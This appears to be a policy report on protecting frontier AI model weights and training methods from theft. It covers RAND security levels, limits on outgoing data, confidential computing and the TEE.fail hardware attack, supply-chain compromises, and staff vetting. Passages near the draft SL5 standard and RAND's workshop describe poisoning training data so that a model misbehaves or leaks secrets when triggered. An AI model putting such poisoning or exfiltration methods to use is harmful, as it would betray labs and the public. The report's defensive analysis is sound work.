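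The main argument for stopping there is that more security could slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to burden researchers very little, and think a lab could reach ISL3 and still look like an ordinary company. ISL4 and ISL5 could mean isolated workplaces and limits on researchers' travel and conversations. A careful lab that accepts such limits alone may fall behind labs that protect their models less well.

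GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this worry led Anthropic to turn SL4 into an industry-wide recommendation, which it does not promise to follow if other companies don't. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly says that some protections are worth much less to society if only one company adopts them.

One lab can reduce the overall risk only so far when others hold equally capable models. Suppose three labs hold equally capable models, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one copy gets out is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If one lab cuts its own risk to 1 percent, the total falls only to about 20 percent. If all three do, it falls to about 3 percent. The benefit of acting alone is probably even smaller, because a thief who finds one lab too difficult can try another.

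The possibility that a thief could steal a similar model from another lab is a strong argument for common rules, but a weaker one for low security. It also assumes that the labs have similar models. When one lab is well ahead, a thief can't get an equivalent model elsewhere, so the leader's own security matters far more.

Anthropic's recommendation also looks too low by its own test. For a model that could replace a research staff, the company wants a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use a stolen copy to help them cause a catastrophe. SL4 should stop most of those states' standard operations, but stealing such a model would justify a top-priority operation. Anthropic seems to recognize the gap, since it also plans ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers.

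Google DeepMind can accept weaker security than it recommends if that matches how other developers protect similar models. This is reasonable for one company trying to stay competitive. But if every lab used the same test, they could all keep their security low indefinitely, each using the others' security to justify its own.

SL3 is still a sensible target for most of what a lab owns. Ordinary failings such as old accounts and unchecked logs contributed to many of the known break-ins at contractors and technology companies. Labs can fix these failings without redesigning their data centers.

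### The case that theft matters less than it seems

Some companies, including China's DeepSeek and Moonshot, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Chinese models have been about seven months behind the best American ones on average since 2023. Distillation helps developers catch up without access to anyone else's weights. One argument from these facts is that a lab that rebuilds itself around secrecy gives up a great deal to protect a lead of a few months, and that a foreign government has little reason to risk stealing a model when it can soon download a comparable one.

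IAPS's *After Mythos*, a think tank paper on national security, gives a similar estimate of seven to eight months. The gap can vary by skill, but an overall lag of months makes it hard to accept the warning in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", at least for models already on sale.

A head start of a few months can still be important. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, defenders can use that time to find and fix them before attackers have an equally good model. Theft of the weights ends the head start early. The thief can also remove the restrictions the lab trained into the model, as someone with an open-weight model can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves, unlike legitimate developers, have no reputation or legal standing to protect.

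The short lag may depend on distillation. If American labs block it, Chinese developers could fall further behind, and stealing weights would become more attractive. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains why nobody knows how much distillation shortens the lag. Measuring this would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well on programming and science, which could mean that they learned from American models or that their developers concentrated on useful skills.

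### What a stolen unreleased model would add

Estimates of the lag rely on models that outsiders can test, so they don't measure how far others are behind a lab's strongest internal model. Distillation doesn't help outsiders catch up with that model, because they can't query it until the lab makes it available.

The thief's lead over everyone else outside the lab would be the time left before the model's release plus the time others need to catch up afterward. If someone steals a model four months before release, and open-weight models match it seven months after release, the thief has it eleven months before anyone can download an equivalent.

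During that time, the thief could use the model to look for unknown software flaws or weaknesses in encryption, like those Anthropic and OpenAI found while testing unreleased models. Defenders outside the lab would have no equivalent model to search with. Some of the benefits could also last after better models appear, since an intelligence service that reads an archive of encrypted messages keeps what it learned.

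The weights would also help the thief train other models. American developers often hide a model's step-by-step reasoning because competitors could train on it. A thief who has the weights can record as much of that reasoning as they like, with no lab watching for suspicious accounts.

The argument that theft hardly matters is therefore fairly convincing for an ordinary released model, but not for an unreleased one with a substantial lead.

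### What China could not steal from American fighters

States have stolen technology before and gained less from it than they hoped. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares two attempts to copy a rival's best weapon. In the first, Germany set out to match HMS Dreadnought, a battleship Britain commissioned in 1906 that made existing ones obsolete. Germany had little experience with advanced warships and made little use of British know-how, but it caught up within three to five years. At Jutland in 1916, the two fleets were about equally accurate, with 2.45 percent of British shots and 2.3 percent of German shots hitting their targets.

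China had far more help when it tried to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter. Chinese hackers had taken about 50 terabytes of data, including stealth fighter designs, and China had acquired an American F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia. It also spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. Yet its J-20 entered service only in 2017, about 20 years after work began, with underpowered engines and a shape that was easier to detect on radar than the F-22's.

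The saving was modest too. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimated price of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20, compared with about $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20 percent, although it works out to 16 to 30 percent at those prices.

They give two reasons why copying has become so difficult. First, a modern weapon requires specialized industry. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not accurate enough to produce them. Second, much of the knowledge exists only in the experience of the people who did the work, and more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to remake a material for its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left.

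This doesn't mean the theft was useless. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019) that having a rival's designs is much better than not having them. Testimony in the USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* attributes improvements in Chinese weapons to both espionage and better manufacturing. The J-20's true performance is secret, and an assessment from 2019 can't show how long the aircraft's weaknesses lasted. But the case does show that a thief's own abilities limit the value of stolen designs.

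That limit largely does not apply to model weights, because they are the finished product. Stealing them is less like stealing a set of blueprints than like stealing a working aircraft that the thief can copy at will.

Training methods are closer to blueprints. The thief's engineers have to adapt them to different computers and data, and may not know which details matter or what the original team tried without success. Gilli and Gilli's argument is therefore reassuring about states without an AI industry, but much less so about China, whose developers already build models that are months behind the best American ones and have the staff to use a stolen method. Much of that method will also be written as code, which is easier to copy than an engineer's experience.

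A stolen model that can do AI research would weaken the argument further. It would supply some of the missing know-how, because it could help the thief's engineers understand and improve the stolen methods.

### What stolen weights are worth to a state short of chips

Chips, unlike model weights, can't be stolen by copying a file. An October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, cited by Just Security, found that the United States controlled about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14 percent. Chinese labs have reduced this disadvantage by using smuggled chips and foreign data centers. Stealing weights would save them the computing needed to train the model, but they would still need chips to run it.

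How much that matters depends on what the state wants to do. Suppose an intelligence service runs 1,000 copies of a stolen model around the clock, each writing 50 tokens a second, or about 4.3 billion tokens a day in total. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper end of RAND's 2024 estimate, this would cost about $22,000 a day, or $8 million a year.

If the state offered the model to 100 million people who each used 10,000 tokens a day, they would need a trillion tokens a day. At the same price, that would cost $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year. Prices differ from model to model, but the public service would still need about 230 times as much computing as the spies do.

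A chip shortage would therefore make it hard for a state to spread a stolen model through its economy, but would do little to stop the state from using the model for espionage or hacking. AI research falls somewhere in between, because the model could suggest thousands of improvements to training, but the state would need more chips to test them.

Distillation has one advantage over theft for such a state. When a Chinese company sends questions to an American model, the American provider's chips produce the answers. CNAS points out that this leaves China's limited computing power free for other work. A company might therefore prefer to distill a released model even if it could steal the weights, but it cannot distill a model that has not been released.

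### The case against secrecy

Security can also do harm. The researchers who invented the transformer published it, and every leading lab now builds on the design. If they had kept it secret, the field would probably have advanced more slowly and fewer companies could have taken part. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is "highly contested" whether society gains more from spreading such broadly useful methods or from controlling them.

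Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a lab does something dangerous. If only a small, vetted group can see a model that does the work of a whole research staff, that group gains great power, and few people can challenge how it uses the model. Nevo proposes that the government own the most secure data centers. Moving the model into one would shift some of that power from companies to the state, but it would not remove the problem.

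In June 2026, the president ordered a group led by the NSA to write a framework for giving the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) criticizes the framework's secrecy. The government can use early access to learn about a model's dangers, but the public can't judge how well it examines them or what else it does with the access.

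Anthropic proposes safeguards against the abuse of power inside labs. It recommends that labs with models able to automate research restrict what every insider, including the chief executive, can do with those models. It also plans to publish reports on the risks of its own models, with sensitive details removed, and to have at least one independent outside expert review the reports. These measures would help only if the reviewers could see enough to disagree with the company and could say so publicly.

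A lab can guard weights closely without hiding how a model behaves, by publishing its test results and letting outside researchers query the model through a controlled connection. Protecting methods is harder to combine with openness because it means limiting what researchers may tell each other and the public. Objections to secrecy therefore apply much more strongly to ISL4 and ISL5 than to tight security for weights. A theft could also concentrate power by giving a foreign government a model that neither its own citizens nor anyone else can scrutinize.

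### Facts that would change the choice

The most important of these facts is probably whether AI has begun to do most of a lab's research. Anthropic has said it would recognize this point if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress in AI doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. If a lab announced either, people who now favor SL4 would have a strong reason to want SL5.

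How much security slows a lab also matters, and nobody has measured this at full scale. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their draft rules might prevent labs from training one model across several distant sites. If they did, and labs found no way around the problem, SL4 would look more reasonable. IAPS proposes a small government and industry pilot that would run models under advanced security and measure the burden. Good results would weaken the claim that strong security slows labs too much, though training a new model is harder to isolate than running a finished one.

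The case that theft matters little depends partly on how far labs' internal models are ahead of their released ones. If the difference is a few weeks, a thief gains little by stealing a model before its release, but if it is a year, a seven-month lag behind released models is a poor measure of what a lab has to lose. If Chinese models kept pace after labs blocked most distillation, their developers would evidently need American models less than many people assume, and stolen weights would be worth less to them.

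The objection that guarding weights makes labs too secretive is much weaker if outside reviewers can still test the strongest models and publish unwelcome findings as security tightens. But if labs start turning reviewers away for security reasons, a higher security level would also shield the labs from criticism.

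## Protecting model weights

RAND consulted outside specialists and drew up a benchmark for each security level, listing the minimum measures a lab would need. The benchmarks are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 also has to meet the benchmarks for all lower levels.

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the new measures address | Hackers using common methods | Insiders, and outsiders with an insider's account | State hackers with many zero-days | A state's top-priority operation |
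| Where the weights may be | Servers only | A few central locations | Isolated machines with a few controlled links | An isolated network or sealed devices |
| Limit on outgoing data | None | 1 percent of the weights' size a year, for researchers running their own code | 5 percent a year over all connections | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
| Independent layers of defense | Not specified | Two | Four | Eight |
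| Security team | Someone on call at all hours | 24 people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is more | About 100 people | At least as many as SL4 |

The specialists disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 list would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

A layer counts as independent if it would hold even if all the others failed. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting through each layer, two independent layers would let through 25 percent of attempts, four about 6 percent and eight about 0.4 percent. But if all eight rely on the same login system, a single flaw in that system defeats them all. RAND therefore wants testers to attack each layer separately and to treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system.

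### Keeping the weights on servers

The most basic rule at SL2 is to keep weights off laptops. People lose laptops, take them abroad and open email attachments on them. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, said that researchers at AI labs sometimes still had weights on their own machines.

At SL2, a lab encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption keys in a separate system. Anyone who works with the weights needs both a password and a physical security key. The lab records what they do in a log that nobody can edit, and it installs security updates on its servers within 21 days. These measures would have stopped or slowed many of the thieves who got into defense contractors' networks with phishing emails and valid passwords. In 2026, RAND said that most frontier developers might already be doing much of what the lower levels require.

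The usual weak point is a forgotten copy of the weights. A researcher makes one for an experiment and leaves it on an unmonitored server when the experiment ends. Nevo lists using such extra, less secure copies among the ways a thief can bypass the main defenses. The lab learns of the copy only if it regularly searches its network for weights files, or if someone else finds the copy first.

Training also produces many copies of the model automatically. A lab saves a snapshot of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals so that it doesn't lose weeks of work when hardware fails. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, says that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) points out that each checkpoint is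 also a portable copy of the model. A lab that guards only the finished weights therefore leaves nearly finished ones exposed.

SL2 includes no measures specifically against insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. An employee with legitimate access already has the password, the security key and a work reason to use them.

### Letting people use the weights without copying them

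At SL3, nobody can read the weights file itself, not even an authorized researcher. RAND suggests three ways for people to work under that rule.

The simplest way to let people use a model without giving them its weights is through a program that accepts only certain requests. Customers send text and get text back. Researchers who want to train the model further can send examples and corrections through a similar program that never displays the weights. Researchers who need more freedom can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but only a very small amount of data can leave it. For work that needs unlimited output, the lab can set up a room whose computers have no network connection and ban people from carrying storage devices in or out.

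A program can easily give away more than it seems to. If a function returns a single weight, for example, an engineer can call it repeatedly until they have the whole model. Many popular tools for debugging models or studying their inner workings break the rule because they need full access to the weights. Researchers who use them have to rewrite them or move to the restricted server or the isolated room, and this is where SL3 starts to slow research down.

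RAND would let at most 100 people use the restricted server and at most 50 use the isolated room. Only 20 could make copies of the weights, and each copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. Some of the specialists insisted that a lab can't protect its weights without cutting access to a few dozen people at most, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable.

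The same restrictions work against outsiders, because an intruder with a stolen account can do only what its owner could. They are usually undermined by exceptions, such as an emergency override that lets one engineer change the code without a second person's approval. To catch unauthorized changes, the security team keeps a read-only copy of the approved software and frequently compares it with what is running. The team has to fix any mismatch, whether an intruder or a mistake caused it.

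A lab can also plant a fake weights file on a server that no employee has any reason to visit, and set an alarm to go off if anyone opens it. Many of the specialists thought such decoys don't work.

### Limits on outgoing data

All of these programs can have flaws. A cap on how fast data can leave protects the weights even if an attacker has taken over the software. Copying out a terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

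| Speed limit | One terabyte | 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| About 12,700 bits per second (5 percent of a terabyte a year) | 20 years | 2 years |
| About 890 bits per second (400 kilobytes an hour, RAND's example for the SL3 server) | 285 years | 29 years |

The last column is there because a thief may not need the whole file. Labs often store each weight as 16 bits, but a model can still work fairly well with 4, which makes the file a quarter of the size. Some models also consist of many specialized parts, and a few of those parts might be dangerous on their own. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the full file.

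A lab needs to cap the total data leaving the server as well as the amount each person can take out. RAND suggests that the SL3 server release no more than 1 percent of the weights' size a year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. It also suggests allowing up to 50 researcher accounts, each limited to 1 gigabyte a month. With only the individual limits, those accounts could together take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of the model. An intruder would have to control most of the accounts to do that, but a cap on the total would prevent it even then.

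The right limit depends on how long an intruder might go unnoticed. The hackers in CISA's 2021 case kept their access for about a year. At 1 megabit per second, they could have copied a one-terabyte model three times in ten months.

### Why a public service can't close the link

A lab that sells access to its model has to let the model's answers leave its network. If 100 million users each receive 10,000 tokens a day, at roughly four bytes per token, the answers come to 4 terabytes a day. Even if the lab limited its outgoing connection to that rate, an attacker could use it to copy out a one-terabyte model in six hours.

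The SL4 limit of 5 percent a year is far too low for such a service. For a one-terabyte model, it allows about 400 tokens a second, enough to serve eight people at once at 50 tokens a second each. The lab could run many isolated installations, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit, but it would need about 29,000 of them to serve 100 million users. An attacker who got into 20 of them could take a different twentieth of the model from each and have a complete copy within a year. Larger models ease the problem, because a model ten times the size is allowed ten times the output.

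The specialists whom RAND consulted argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the numbers, whether a strict limit is practical seems to depend on how the model is used. It is easy to impose on an unreleased model that a few hundred researchers use, but close to impossible for a mass-market chatbot. Guo and Tomlinson likewise suggest rate limits only for some high-security data centers.

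A public service therefore has to rely more on inspecting outgoing data. Software can raise an alarm when output doesn't look like text or when one connection carries far more data than usual. But an attacker who disguises the weights as ordinary answers and stays below the usual volume may not set off an alarm. The lab can also test its limits on outgoing traffic by placing a harmless program next to the weights and having it repeatedly try to contact the internet. If a message gets through, there is a route out that the lab didn't know about.

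### What Anthropic disclosed in May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published when the company released Claude Opus 4, calls its limits on outbound data "preliminary" and gives no speeds or sizes. The company expected the limits to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they weren't yet. It also said that setting limits had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, and that it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

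The limits were among more than 100 new measures. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic said it still had to reduce exceptions to its rules and bypasses of them.

Anthropic did not intend these measures to stop states that target the company specifically, or insiders who can obtain access to the systems that process the weights. The approval rule makes theft harder for those insiders, but the company did not claim it could stop them, so its standard for protection against insiders was lower than RAND's SL3.

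### Moving the protection into hardware

A leading state may have many zero-days, so at SL4 a lab no longer relies on software to enforce its most important rules. For example, it can enforce the limit on outgoing data with a cable that physically can't carry more. That limit holds even if an intruder takes over the server and changes its settings.

RAND's list applies the same idea elsewhere. Requests reach the weights only through a special-purpose chip that can't run other programs. Logs leave through a data diode, which passes data in only one direction, so an intruder can't go back and erase them. Technicians remove microphones, speakers and wireless parts, and nobody brings a phone near the machines. Even two people together can't enter without someone else's approval. Changes to the code that guards the weights wait at least 24 hours, so an attacker who has taken over several employees'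 computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could meet these requirements, because the lab needs at least a separate room for its machines. It also expects SL4 to reduce convenience and productivity much more than the lower levels do.

Monitoring is also stricter at SL4, where the security team has to match every communication to one of a few known, legitimate kinds and investigate any that don't fit. Research constantly produces new kinds of traffic, so a tired team may start approving unfamiliar traffic without investigating it. One sign of this would be a list of approved kinds that keeps growing while the number of investigations falls.

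### Confidential computing

Encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before using them. On an ordinary computer, anyone who controls the operating system can then read them, including a cloud company's administrator or an intruder.

Confidential computing is meant to protect data while a chip processes it. The chip decrypts the data only inside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and its hardware prevents the rest of the machine, and even the machine's owner, from reading that area.

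Before the lab sends any weights, it needs proof that the chip is genuine. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts up, it computes a digital fingerprint of its software and signs the fingerprint with that key, which is called attestation. The lab checks the signature and the fingerprint, and only then releases the key that decrypts the weights. The chip runs the model and sends out only the answers.

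RAND's specialists overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, though in 2024 it was not yet ready for large-scale use with AI chips. Several weaknesses remained in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial versions aren't designed to stop an attacker who physically tampers with the hardware. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere demonstrated such an attack, called TEE.fail. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors.

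According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell AI chips rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. An attacker who defeats the main processor's protected area can therefore endanger the AI chip too. TEE.fail reported that stolen processor keys could help an attacker fake proof that an NVIDIA chip was running in protected mode.

Approving each operation separately doesn't guarantee security, because an attacker may be able to combine several harmless operations into one that leaks the weights. Researchers have proposed two remedies. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the AI chip check that operations run in an approved order and requires no trust in the main processor. A lab could instead merge many operations into a few large ones and verify each as a whole, which needs no help from the chip's maker but makes the software harder to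 write.

If an ordinary attack on the software changes its fingerprint, the lab sees the mismatch and withholds the decryption key. But an attacker who has stolen a chip's signing key can fake a proof that looks genuine, and the lab then sends the weights to the wrong machine without warning. Guards, tamper-evident cases and physical inspections are then the only remaining protection.

### Full isolation

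At SL5, a lab trains its model on a network with no connection to the outside world. Several people have to approve anything that leaves. The lab moves data on media that hold at most a hundredth of the weights, and no more than 50 gigabytes in total may leave each month. At that rate, a full copy of a one-terabyte model could still leave in 20 months, so a lab with a model that small would need a lower cap or very careful reviewers.

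RAND proposes a different solution for serving customers, a sealed device that would hold the weights, answer questions and have no function for copying the weights out. It would resemble the hardware security modules in which companies that vouch for the identity of websites keep their most valuable keys. Those modules can use a key but never reveal it. In 2024, RAND knew of nobody who had built such a device for AI. Serving a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange data, and how sealed devices could do that safely was an open question.

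Under these rules, armed guards protect the site, nobody works on the system alone, and inspectors check the equipment about once a week for drill holes and swapped cables. If the lab loses a decryption key, it can never recover the data. If the system breaks down, engineers can't plug in an outside laptop to find out why.

Malware can still get into an isolated network, as it did through the infected flash drive in 2008. Network logs don't record data that someone physically carries out, so any evidence would be a missing disk or an unapproved transfer.

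### The draft SL5 standard

Companies can't fully follow RAND's list for SL5 because some of the technology doesn't exist. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard (Thiergart et al., version 0.1, March 2026) is more detailed, with 43 controls in five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain. All but one of the controls add to an entry in NIST SP 800-53, a federal catalog of security measures, so a lab that already uses the catalog can see what is new.

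The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. A lab can tighten its password rules in a week, but a chip's security features have to be in the design before manufacturing starts, so a lab that asks for them once the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation. Shielded buildings and staff vetting programs also take a long time. The task force started with these measures to meet its target of 2028 or 2029, and left most of the others for later versions.

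The standard describes an isolated network with "weight enclaves" inside it. Only systems that need direct access to the weights belong in an enclave, and they run only code that has passed testing and carries a valid signature. Nobody can interactively write and test code there. AI models design and run their experiments on confined machines elsewhere on the isolated network, where the rules on new code are looser.

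Each enclave has a physical limit on how much data can leave it. To stay under that limit, the lab can discard the model's step-by-step reasoning and send out only the conclusion. It could also send out only the plan for an experiment and have a weaker model outside the enclave carry it out.

Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that few engineers would agree to move to a data center in the desert. The isolated network can extend to offices in cities such as San Francisco, but those offices have to meet the same building rules as the data center. They can't have windows unless safety codes require them, all equipment must be wired, and people enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors. An attacker nearby could learn something from radio signals that escape the racks holding the weights, so the racks need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of those signals by a factor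 of 10 billion.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't set the speed limit for the enclaves or established whether suitable chips will arrive in time. They also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

It is also unclear whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a leading state. The draft calls for two encryption devices from different manufacturers at each link, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. The enclaves still can't connect to each other directly, so large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted disks. The rules might therefore prevent training across several sites, unless couriers carried updates between them every day.

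Attackers can also hide material in training data that makes a model misbehave later. The poisoned model may behave normally until something triggers the flaw. The draft requires labs to quarantine and screen everything from outside, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that current screening methods fail against sophisticated attackers. The draft therefore tells labs to record which version of the screening software checked each item, so they can recheck the items when better software becomes available.

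### RAND's inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a data center used only for inference, which means running models that are already trained. Its parts would be strictly separated, and data diodes would control the direction in which data can move. Engineers would prove mathematically that the designs of the most critical components meet their specifications.

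RAND considers such a center an SL5 facility and says that proven technologies are enough to build one today. Two years earlier, it had called SL5 impossible. Running one fixed model is much simpler than supporting a whole research lab, which makes the new claim more plausible. But the claim is still about a design, and RAND itself recommends beginning with detailed engineering and prototypes.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe similar choices for a center that has to withstand attacks by a state. Their center would operate intermittently, tolerate delays, and have fixed software, custom equipment, no networking and very few people on site. Leaving out a feature removes any flaws an attacker could find in it. They conclude that adding controls to general-purpose systems has "limited upside".

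| | Draft SL5 standard | RAND's inference data center |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training, research and use inside the lab | Running a trained model |
| Outside connections | None; encrypted links only between the lab's own sites | Limited, controlled by one-way devices |
| Software | New code allowed after testing and signing | Fixed |
| What users give up | Public access to the protected model, and possibly training across several sites | Broad connectivity, frequent software changes and easy physical access |
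| Readiness | Needs better chips; aims for 2028 or 2029 | Buildable now, according to RAND |

Neither design suits a mass-market chatbot. The draft standard rules out public connections, though a lab could still sell weaker models from ordinary data centers. RAND recommends its inference center for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A lab could plausibly use both designs, training a model under the draft standard and then moving the finished weights to an inference center that serves a few government customers.

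If someone discovers a flaw in a component of fixed software, the center may have to keep running the flawed version until an update passes a slow approval process. Mathematical proofs help only with the properties that engineers thought to specify. The center might first learn of a flaw from a public report about the same component in someone else's system.

### Chips, cloud companies and open-source code

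The SolarWinds customers who installed a hidden backdoor were following security experts' advice to install signed updates from known suppliers. AI labs depend on suppliers at least as heavily. Their most important purchase is AI hardware, and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that so few companies make it that buyers have little leverage over them.

The draft SL5 standard tells labs to put security features into purchase contracts while a chip is still in development, and to test a sample on delivery. The tests check that the chip rejects unsigned software and that the main processor can't read the chip's memory. They can't rule out a hidden flaw added during manufacturing. X-rays and electrical tests may reveal altered parts, but a chip accepts any software that carries its manufacturer's signature, so an attacker who controls the signing process can pass every check.

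Many labs run their models in other companies' data centers. At SL3, RAND would not let labs share a machine with other customers. Guo and Tomlinson explain that a malicious customer may break out of its own section of a shared machine and reach a neighbor's data. Anthropic requires its partners to match its own controls, including code review by several people and protection against insiders. A lab may still struggle to notice a breach at a partner, because the partner keeps many of the logs. In 2023, the State Department caught the intruders in its Microsoft email only because it had paid extra for detailed logs.

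Another weakness is the small separate computer in each server that lets technicians restart the server or replace its basic software remotely. An attacker who reaches the network connecting these computers can spread through an entire cluster. Monitoring software on the main servers may miss the attack because the small computers work independently of it. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating that network and guarding it as closely as anything else the lab owns.

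Open-source code is the hardest part of the supply chain to control, because AI software is built from many components written by many people. In December 2022, attackers inserted a malicious component into a version of PyTorch, one of the main programs for building AI models. In 2024, a Microsoft engineer noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool installed on a huge number of computers. Whoever planted it had spent about two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer.

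At SL4, a lab runs only programs that its security team has reviewed. RAND thinks the popular AI platforms would probably fail a strict review because they rely on so much other code, so the lab would have to do a lot of work to secure them or write its own. The lab can also require proof that each program was built from the stated source code through a protected process. Such proof would catch tampering like that at SolarWinds, but it doesn't show that the source code itself is free of malicious code. At SL5, a lab writes all of its software itself or gets it from an exceptionally reliable source, such as a national security agency.

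### Where existing standards fall short

Labs can choose from many general security standards, including the one defense contractors follow for controlled unclassified information. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most common standards with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models. Many of the standards' measures still apply there, but several of their assumptions don't.

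Most traffic in AI training flows among the chips inside the data center, so it doesn't reach security equipment placed at the boundary with the outside world on the assumption that the most important traffic crosses there. It also moves too fast for common inspection tools, and the connections between chips often have no point where a lab could install such tools. An intruder who is already inside is therefore harder to detect than in an ordinary office network.

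Alarms are also harder to act on in a training cluster than in an office, where disconnecting a suspicious computer disrupts little. Disconnecting part of a cluster may stop a run that has been going for weeks, so a security team will be under pressure to wait until it is certain the threat is real. The study recommends that labs write plans for such events in advance and adapt NIST SP 800-53 until a dedicated standard exists. The SL5 Task Force also started from SP 800-53.

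NIST has begun work on guidelines for AI data centers. In the July 2026 draft, Guo and Tomlinson divide a data center into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management. They consider the access zone more exposed than in a traditional supercomputer center, because it handles requests from customers and exchanges data with outside systems. Monitoring in the management zone has to cover a larger and more varied flow of activity without slowing the computing.

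The draft analyzes threats and gives basic recommendations, but it sets no requirements. It leaves security for the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to separate work. NIST accepted comments on the draft until September 25, 2026. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new AI data centers, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that these are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Shielding, separate rooms and secure chips are much harder to add once a building is finished and full of equipment.

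## Protecting research secrets and vetting the people who know them

The defenses for model weights work partly because the file is so large. If a lab limited outgoing data to 400 kilobytes an hour, a thief would need centuries to copy a one-terabyte model but could still take more than 100 pages of plain text every hour. Many training methods can be explained in a page or two, and a researcher could describe one over the phone without touching the lab's network.

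A lab can close a departing employee's accounts and collect the laptop, but the employee still knows which experiments worked and which failed. To protect its methods, a lab therefore has to control who learns them, and that interferes with daily work much more than securing a server does.

### How RAND studied the problem

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues began their study, which RAND published in July 2026, with a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts came in person and another ten contributed separately. The experts judged which attackers could carry out each kind of theft and how well defenses would work. The researchers compared the ratings of attackers with those of defenses to find where a draft security level was too weak or stricter than necessary, and interviewed eight experts to check the results.

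Of the 44 attacks on the final list, 38 come from RAND's 2024 study of model weights and six are new. Three of the new ones involve watching or listening from outside the building, through hidden devices inside it or over someone's shoulder. In the fourth, a former employee takes valuable knowledge to a new job. The fifth is elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation until the other person gives something away. In the sixth, someone plants material in training data so that a model later reproduces secrets when it encounters a particular phrase or date.

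Looking over someone's shoulder often works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments at 46 companies in which hired testers got sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts just by looking around. AI researchers are especially vulnerable to elicitation, in which a spy draws out information through conversation, because they are used to discussing their work at conferences and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

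The experts' ranking of human intelligence as the top threat fits the public record, since Linwei Ding and several of the worst thieves at defense contractors were employees. But the ranking is based on what participants stressed in discussion, and RAND's appendices don't include the detailed scores promised in the main text. Three of the 20 participants specialized in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge how spies recruit people than how much the defenses would slow a lab down.

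### From need-to-know to isolated sites

RAND mainly recommends compartmentalization. The lab divides its secrets into groups and gives each person access only to the groups they need, so one theft or one disloyal employee exposes only some of them. ISL1 has no compartments and adds only basics, such as nondisclosure agreements and intrusion alarms, to the security benchmark for model weights. Each higher level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

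| | ISL2 | ISL3 | ISL4 | ISL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees a method | Teams that need it, as managers judge | People on a formal list | People on the list, two at a time for the most sensitive material | Staff who work in that compartment alone |
| What enforces the limits | Habit and account permissions | Access software, file labels and logs | Separate encryption keys and the operating system | Separate sites and suppliers |
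| Checks on staff | Security training and exit procedures | Background checks and behavior monitoring | Travel approval, reports of relationships and searches at exits | Government clearance or an equivalent |
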